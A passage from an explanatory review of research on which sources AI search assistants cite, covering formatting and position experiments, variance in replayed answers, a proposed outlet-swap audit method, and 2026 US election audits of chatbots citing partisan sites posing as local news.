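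Formatting had no clear effect on whether the model cited the target at all. The estimated increase was 4.5 points (interval −1.4 to 10.4). With 89 facts, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

Citations of an individual page could still change sharply between versions. Two US State Department pages explained in nearly the same words that some countries require a passport to be valid for six more months. The model never cited one of them, the target, when its text was in plain paragraphs, but cited it three or four times when the text had headings and lists. It cited the other page in every version.

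The headings and lists may not have caused the extra citations, because the two texts also differed in some of their wording. To test the formatting alone, the researchers kept every word of the plain text in order and put each sentence on its own line with a list marker. This raised the target's chance of a citation by 6.7 points across all the pairs, but lowered it by 8.3 points when they ran the test again on 30 of the facts. The study therefore gives publishers little evidence that turning every article into a list would earn more citations.

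The check on a second model was weak. Grok 4.3 wrote answers from GPT-5.4's saved searches for 56 pairs from an earlier round. Only 44.7% of its first answers followed the required citation format. Headings and lists raised the target's chance of being cited by 0.9 points in those first answers, and by 5.6 points after the researchers asked Grok to correct the format where necessary. In about 70% of cases, the two models agreed on whether to cite the target.

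All these results come from one search tool and everyday questions, with no test of political news. The instructions also required the model to cite a source for every factual sentence, and the agent's original answers contained a median of 29 citation markers. Amani and colleagues found that assistants in everyday use average between one and eight citations per answer, so the increase of half a citation might not carry over to them.

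### Why constructed pairs gave the opposite result

*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) found that a page's position was decisive and its formatting hardly mattered. The team, from the software company Sprinklr, ran 252,000 trials on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 100 product reviews and replaced the brand and publisher names with invented ones. GPT-4o then wrote pairs of versions that differed in one of 18 ways, such as whether the review gave the price. In each trial, a model received a made-up search record containing only the two pages in a pair, and the team recorded which page it cited first.

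When two pages differed only in their order, the estimated odds that a model would cite the first page first were at least 1,795 to 1 for every model tested. Organizing the text into sections instead of dense paragraphs gave odds between 0.78 and 1.68, where 1 means no effect. Staying on topic, giving a price, and having a recent rather than an old date all had large effects in every model.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. About 86% of the answers that Vishwakarma and colleagues collected contained exactly one address, so the page listed second usually received no citation. In *CITECHOICE*, the agent usually cited several pages, so it could cite both pages in a pair. The constructed pages were also nearly identical, so the models had little besides their order to distinguish them, while real pages that support the same fact usually differ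 in many other ways.

The choice of measure could also have hidden an effect of formatting. In *CITECHOICE*, the clear benefit of headings and lists was that answers cited a page more times, mostly when they would have cited it anyway. A test that records only the first citation would miss these extra citations.

Neither setting closely matches a commercial assistant that retrieves dozens of pages and cites four. Order might matter more there than it did in *CITECHOICE*, because fewer pages can be cited, but less than in the constructed pairs, because the pages differ more. To find out, an auditor has to replay searches with the product's usual number of results and citations.

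### How much changes by chance

A replay keeps the search the same, but the model still writes a slightly different answer each time. The researchers reran 120 of the edited records without further changes. The model changed its decision on whether to cite the target in 15% of them, and gave the target the same number of citations in only 62%. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to a low 0.2, so a product with a higher setting might vary more.

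This matters most for single cases. If the model cites an outlet in the original record but not in the edited one, the edit may not be the cause. The average effect on the number of citations was much steadier. For 30 of the facts, it was 0.54 in the first run and 0.55 in the second, although the results for individual facts often changed.

From these repeated runs, the researchers estimated that chance in writing the answer caused 45% of the variance in the effects measured with a single run per version. The other 55% came from real differences between cases, since headings may help one page and do nothing for another. Repeating each version k times and averaging the results reduces only the first part:

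variance with k runs / variance with one run = 0.55 + 0.45/k

With five runs, this is 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64, so the variance falls to 64% of its former size. The width of the confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the interval becomes 20% narrower. Even unlimited repeats could not reduce the variance below 55% of its former size.

Adding new pairs reduces both parts. An auditor could match the precision of five runs per pair by using 56% more pairs with one run each, which would take less than a third as many answers. Repeats make sense when answers are easy to generate and new pairs are hard to produce, as they were here, because each pair needed a search, a check of the evidence and a human reviewer. The 45% is a rough estimate from 30 facts.

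Chance affects citations more when the search is also rerun. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, a paper by a company that sells such measurements, reports a test in which researchers sent ChatGPT 100 questions three times on each of 12 occasions in July 2026. Repeating a question on the same occasion accounted for 66% of the variance in which domains ChatGPT cited, while the day and occasion together accounted for less than 4%. By the paper's calculation, a page missing from three answers in a row could still have a true chance of citation as high as 63%.

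### Swapping the outlet in a saved search

No published study appears to have replayed an agent's news searches with only the outlet changed. *CITECHOICE* did not vary the publisher. Vishwakarma and colleagues deliberately removed publishers' names, though they suggest adding real ones as a next step. Other experiments that swapped source labels have shown that a name can affect a model's choice, but the researchers supplied the articles instead of using a record of an agent's search.

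Several experiments come close. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) gave three models search results in which one document held the answer, and changed only the labels saying whether a human or an AI had written each document. In one test, GPT-4 cited the right document for 72.2% of questions when that document had the human label and the others had the AI label, and for 65.0% when the labels were reversed. Llama 3 and Mistral showed similar gaps. These models are now old, and the labels named a type of author rather than an outlet.

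*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied news citations directly and found that the outlet influenced them more than the content did. Song and colleagues took agents' real search results, hid the sites' names and addresses, and then restored them. Restoring them widened the gap between preferred and avoided sites by about 12 percentage points on average, and in most models the address alone accounted for over 80% of the change. But this study recorded which product, hotel or paper an agent selected, not which outlet a written answer cited.

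The *CITECHOICE* method would need only a small change to test how the outlet affects citation. Each result in its saved records has an identifier, a title, an address, a publication date, an author and the text. An auditor would choose two articles from different outlets that the same search returned and that support the same fact, then swap the outlets' domains in the addresses and their names wherever they appear in the titles, author lines and text. The dates should stay with the articles, because a recent date can make a citation more likely. The model would write the answer again from the original and swapped versions, with the articles in both orders.

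Suppose that article X really came from outlet A and article Y from outlet B, and that the model cites them in these shares of its answers:

| | With outlet A's name | With outlet B's name |
|---|---|---|
| Article X | 70% | 55% |
| Article Y | 60% | 50% |

The original log would show only that the model cited A's article in 70% of answers and B's in 50%, a gap of 20 points. The swap divides this gap into two parts:

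effect of the outlet = average of (70 − 55) and (60 − 50) = 12.5 points

effect of the article = average of (70 − 60) and (55 − 50) = 7.5 points

In this invented example, most of outlet A's lead comes from its name. If the two columns had been identical, the whole lead would have come from the article.

Other parts of the saved record can conflict with the swapped outlet. If the agent's query used "site:" to limit the search to outlet A's domain, a result from outlet B would look like an error, so the auditor should analyse those searches separately. Other pages in the record may credit the story to its original publisher. The model may also recognize a well-known article from its training, which is a reason to use articles published after the training ended. As a control, the auditor could change part of an address without changing the outlet, to check whether the editing itself has an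 effect.

Free software can already do much of this. TRACE, the program used for the memory tests in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, can hold the search results constant and records everything the model receives. It can also run the versions in random order, so that a model update halfway through does not affect one version more than the other.

The auditor has to control the search tool. Anthropic's tool encrypts the page text, so a test of Claude would have to use a different one. That test would show how Claude treats outlets' names, but not which pages Anthropic's tool would have returned.

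Replaying the answering step also misses any effect an outlet's name has on the agent's next search. An agent may look for confirmation of a report from a little-known site but stop searching if the same report is attributed to Reuters. To test this, the auditor could swap the names after the first search and let the agent continue. The later searches would also vary by chance, so the test would need more runs.

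Even the simple version needs a large sample. If the outlet's effect varies as much between cases as the effect of formatting did in *CITECHOICE*, an auditor would need about 260 independent questions, with one run per version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. With five runs per version, the auditor would need only about 165 questions, but would have to collect about 3,300 answers instead of 1,000.

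## Audits of AI assistants during elections

Elections give auditors baselines that most subjects lack, including polls, previous results and an official list of candidates. They also set a deadline, because nobody can later collect the answers that voters received in the last week of a campaign.

### Polls, past results and news coverage as baselines

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, March 2026) audited Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo, ChatGPT and Copilot during the 2024 elections for the European Parliament in June and the US presidency in November, collecting results in the week before each.

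The team tested the search engines with automated browsers in five European countries and 15 places in the United States. The browsers typed the same query at the same time, then started afresh for the next one. They connected through home internet addresses, which reduces the risk of the location errors that Google once made with rented servers. The queries, such as "who should I vote for US elections 2024", named no party or politician. The team collected 4,358 pages of search results, but only about 200 chatbot answers.

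The researchers counted mentions of parties and politicians, in headlines and web addresses for the search engines and in the full text for the chatbots. These counts measure which parties and politicians get attention, not which outlets the products cite. A left-leaning newspaper's article warning about a far-right party counts as a mention of the radical right. A product could therefore favour the radical right on this measure and still cite mostly left-leaning outlets, as several audits of AI search products have found.

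The team then compared each political group's share of the mentions with three baselines:

overrepresentation = (group's share of mentions) − (group's share in the baseline)

In Europe, Google mentioned the radical right far more than any of the baselines would predict.

| Baseline | Google's overrepresentation of the radical right |
|---|---|
| Seats after the 2019 election | 32 percentage points |
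| Polls just before the 2024 election | 30 percentage points |
| Coverage in popular news outlets | 17 percentage points |

The last two rows imply that news outlets gave the radical right about 13 points more attention than its support in the polls. An auditor who used only the polls as a baseline would have blamed Google for attention that the press had given. News coverage does not explain the other 17 points. Damião and colleagues suggest that more people may have searched for these parties, or that the parties may have been better at getting their pages ranked. The European search audit also used only six queries, each in English and the local language, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect on the result.

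ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would predict, but not more than news coverage would. The tested version had no web access, so this result reflects what the model learned in training rather than its choice of sources. Copilot could search the web, and in the United States it raised a similar mix of issues to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. That suggests Bing influenced Copilot's answers, but the two chatbots together gave only 77 answers for the United States.

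Google gave the two American parties similar visibility. But when queries asked about issues, 83% of the issues in its results mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which mattered to almost everyone, reduced the figure to 62%.

Polls are a less natural baseline when a chatbot recommends a candidate. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* compares polls with the candidates that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok picked in answer to the same daily questions. Relative to the polls, the chatbots leaned Republican in the Senate races in Alaska, Iowa and Maine, and Democratic in the Ohio Senate and Alaska governor's races. One published question was which candidate best matched a voter who wanted to limit oil drilling. The right answer doesn't depend on how popular each candidate is, so a gap between the picks and the polls isn't necessarily a bias.

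### Partisan sites posing as local news

In the 2026 US midterm elections, auditors looked more closely at sources. Their main concern was "pink slime", politically motivated websites that present themselves as independent local news and that predate AI search. *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had identified at least 1,265 of them by June 2024, more than the number of American newspaper sites. According to the Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news*, both progressive and conservative groups fund such sites, most of which lack locally reported content.

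In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots through Politico. Its election questions related to twelve partisan sites, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, but only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

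| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are based on 24 answers per chatbot, so Copilot led Claude by one answer. ChatGPT's true rate on such prompts could plausibly be from about 51% to 85%. However, the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably too large to be due to chance.

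NewsGuard chose prompts that involved the sites it was looking for, which is a sensible way to test whether chatbots will cite them but doesn't show how often voters see them. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the finding that chatbots fail to label partisan sources, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often. If they published three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning sites, the chatbots cited both sides at about the same rate per article. To check this, an auditor would have to count the articles each site published about the races in the prompts.

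The chatbots may have had difficulty telling who ran the sites. The web address of one site, *The Alaska Independent*, was registered on 30 May 2026, probably too late for most of the models to have learned about it in training. In August, a local newspaper, the *Juneau Independent*, reported that American Independent Media was behind the site and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind a rival site, *The Alaska Navigator*. To warn voters about who ran a site, a chatbot would have had to search for its publisher as well as for the race.

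In October, the American public broadcaster NPR tested a newer network of sites that mostly promoted Democrats. The security firm VisionHeight had identified 37 websites that probably had the same operator. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that all but one of their addresses were registered within eight minutes of each other. Ten of the sites posed as local news outlets, and each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House of Representatives race. The *Kalamazoo Beacon*, for example, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the network, and the Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement.

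NPR wrote 37 questions and put each one to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 answers (51%). When NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven questions. The network's sites did not appear on Google's first page of results or in its AI Overviews.

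Like NewsGuard, NPR already knew which sites it was looking for, and at least some of its questions concerned candidates the network covered, so the 51% is not a rate for election questions in general. NPR also asked each question only once, and acknowledged that the answers could change from one run to the next. After telling OpenAI about the sites, NPR repeated one query five times. ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time, but only some of the answers said that McCann had the most detailed plan on affordability.

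Sites can influence chatbots without posing as newspapers. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes results from tests by *The Washington Post*. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one person built with AI, in 22% of its answers about the election, and Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established guides from nonprofit organizations but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests, so a single round could have given a misleading picture of its sources.

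### What the models searched for before the Senate elections

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, which works out to about five per model per race each day. They also recorded what the models searched for, found and cited, rather than starting from a list of suspect sites.

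The question left each model to choose what a voter needed to know, and the models chose differently before they had seen any search results.

| Model | What it searched for | Its most-used news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Mostly candidates' positions, rarely polls | AP News |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, candidates' positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Gemini | Mostly candidates' positions, rarely polls | PBS |
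| Grok | Candidates, issues and how to vote | *The New York Times* |

GPT and Claude also cited different kinds of sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind of site. More than half of its citations went to news, with Wikipedia and polls also prominent. Wikipedia was also a common source in the United States study earlier that year, accounting for 12.3% of all links.

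Some of these differences probably came from the models' search queries. A model that looks up a candidate's position is likely to find the candidate's website, while one that looks up polls is likely to find news reports about them. Some models also cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any website that combines polls. Betting odds estimate a candidate's chance of winning rather than their share of support, so a candidate with 52% support in the polls might have an 80% chance of winning.

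GPT's use of campaign sites shows why the share of partisan sources can be misleading. A campaign site is as one-sided as the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, but readers can usually tell whose site it is from the address. It may also be the best source for a candidate's promises. An auditor should count openly partisan and disguised sites separately, and check whether a model cites the campaigns of both main candidates in a race.

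Yahoo's lead in Claude's citations is also hard to interpret, because Yahoo republishes articles from many other outlets. A different outlet could come first if citations were counted by original publisher.

When two models received the same question on the same day, most pairs had less than 10% of their sources in common. Chance accounts for some of this, because even one model cites different pages when it answers a question twice. The overlap between models is best compared with the overlap between one model's own answers on the same day, which an auditor could calculate from five runs a day. In the test by Schulte and colleagues, the sources cited for repeated consumer questions overlapped by well over 10% on average, which suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the low overlap between models.

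This audit represents ordinary election questions better than the NewsGuard and NPR tests do, although it used only one wording. Senate races receive far more coverage than city council races, so the models had more sources to choose from. A voter asking about a less prominent office might get a much narrower selection of sources.

### Why chatbots did better on foreign propaganda

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test with a more favourable result, which NPR and NewsGuard published at the end of August, before either of their midterm tests. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR sent the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

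The chatbots debunked the false story in about three quarters of their answers and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180, or 6.7%. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure if every relevant link on it gave only false information. The two measures differ slightly in the search engines' favour, because a search page could pass with one accurate link that the user never opened, while a chatbot had to challenge the story in its answer. This difference makes the chatbots' lower failure rate more convincing.

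The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries mostly got the stories right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context.

The chatbots' success is consistent with the midterm results because the tests measured different things. In August, the researchers checked whether an answer rejected a false claim. In September and October, they checked whether an answer cited a partisan site, even if everything it took from the site was true. The *Kalamazoo Beacon* could describe McCann's policies accurately and still mislead readers about who was speaking and what it had left out, so a chatbot that is good at spotting false claims would find nothing to reject.

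The reverse can also happen, when an assistant attributes a false claim to a reputable outlet. In the August test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. An audit that scored outlets by reputation would have counted *Le Point* as a reliable source.

Some audits combine accuracy and source choice in one score. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Nearly 36% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The 90% figure alone doesn't show how often source selection failed.

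The wording of the questions also affects an audit's results. NewsGuard explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that its regular audits include leading questions and prompts that imitate people trying to spread false claims, because these test the models where the risk is greatest. It also warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different outputs, partly because new reporting has appeared. Dating the results is therefore useful, but it doesn't replace repeating the questions on the same day.

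### Scarcity, search ranking or the model's preference

A chatbot may cite a partisan site because little else exists on the question (*scarcity*), because the search tool places the site above better pages (*ranking*), or because the model receives better pages and cites the partisan one anyway (*preference*). More local journalism would help with scarcity, but the search company would have to correct the ranking, and the model's developer would have to correct the preference.

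Researchers call a query a "data void" when little authoritative content exists for it. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, cites earlier work showing that pro-Kremlin operations have used such voids to push their sources up the rankings. An article in Lawfare describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. These outlets need fewer articles to dominate the results for more obscure questions.

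In the NPR test, ChatGPT cited a site called the *Wolverine State Report* for all five of the Michigan city council candidates it covered. Few outlets write about council candidates, so the search tool may have had little else to return. Official pages can also disappear. Researchers from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that many of the broken links in chatbots' election answers led to government sources (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The Trump administration had removed various publications related to election security.

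Coverage of a race can exist but be unavailable to an AI product. Many reliable news sites block AI crawlers, while the network that NPR investigated explicitly allowed a long list of them. If a newspaper published the best article on the race but the search tool cannot reach it, the model has to choose from the remaining sources.

Studies of false claims offer some evidence that scarcity matters. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had addressed. The fact-checks may have caused the difference, but fact-checkers don't choose narratives at random, and the ones they choose may be easier to recognize as false.

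A shortage of nonpartisan sources cannot fully explain the midterm results. ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 70.8% of its answers to NewsGuard, while Grok did so in 29.2%. If only partisan sites had been available, their rates should have been closer, unless Grok more often answered without sources. Gemini also answered 30 of NPR's questions without citing the network.

Evidence from Google suggests that search ranking is part of the cause. VisionHeight found at least one of the network's sites on Google's first page in early October, above the established election guide Ballotpedia. Google then detected a breach of its rules and took "swift action". By the time NPR ran its test, the sites were no longer on the first page, and neither Gemini nor AI Overviews cited them. Google says its AI features use its search engine's ranking systems, so removing or demoting the sites could have kept them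 from the model. However, NPR did not test Gemini before Google acted, so Gemini might not have cited the sites even then.

There is no similar evidence about ChatGPT's search tool. NPR recorded what ChatGPT cited, but not the other pages it received. ChatGPT's model probably had not learned to favor the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, because the site was only about five weeks old. It could still have favored a name that sounds like a local newspaper or text that answered the question directly. Many of the network's articles used a question-and-answer format, and each site had a plain-text file listing its articles, apparently for AI systems to read. These features could raise a page in the ranking or make the model more likely to cite it.

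The change in Claude's use of the Ballot Brief is ambiguous in the same way. Claude's search tool may have added the guide to its index or ranked it higher between the two rounds, or Anthropic may have updated the model.

The audits differ in how far they can separate these causes:

| Audit | Scarcity | Ranking | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damião and colleagues | Partly, by comparing results with news coverage | Partly, for search engines | No |
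| NewsGuard, September | Can show only that it isn't the whole cause | No | No |
| NPR, October | Can show only that it isn't the whole cause | Partly, for Google | No |
| Miyazaki and Thompson | No, without a list of what was available | Partly, from the pages each model found | Partly, by comparing pages found with pages cited |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August | No | Partly, for search engines | No |

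Miyazaki and Thompson come closest to separating search ranking from model preference, because their records cover both the pages each model found and the pages it cited. An auditor would still have to swap the outlets' names in a saved search to rule out relevance as the reason for a model's choice.

An auditor could separate the three causes more directly by excluding the suspect sites. OpenAI's developer interface can block chosen domains, so the auditor could proceed as follows:

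1. Ask the question normally and save the search results. If the model cites the partisan site although an independent page in the results supports the same point, count the case as preference.
2. If there is no such page, block the partisan site and ask again. If a suitable independent page now appears, count the case as ranking.
3. If none appears, search for one by hand. If none exists, count the case as scarcity. If one exists but the search tool cannot find it even by its headline, the tool probably lacks access to it.

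Suppose a model cites partisan sites in 100 answers. In 45 of them, the search results already included a suitable page. In another 35, one appeared only after the auditor blocked the partisan site, and in the other 20, none appeared. Correcting the model's preference could have changed at most 45 of the citations. The model may write different queries the second time, so the auditor should repeat the runs with and without the block and save the queries to check that the suitable page appeared because of the block and not because of a different query.

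The procedure works only while the sites are still in the search results. In NPR's case, they were gone from Google's first page within weeks, before the election.
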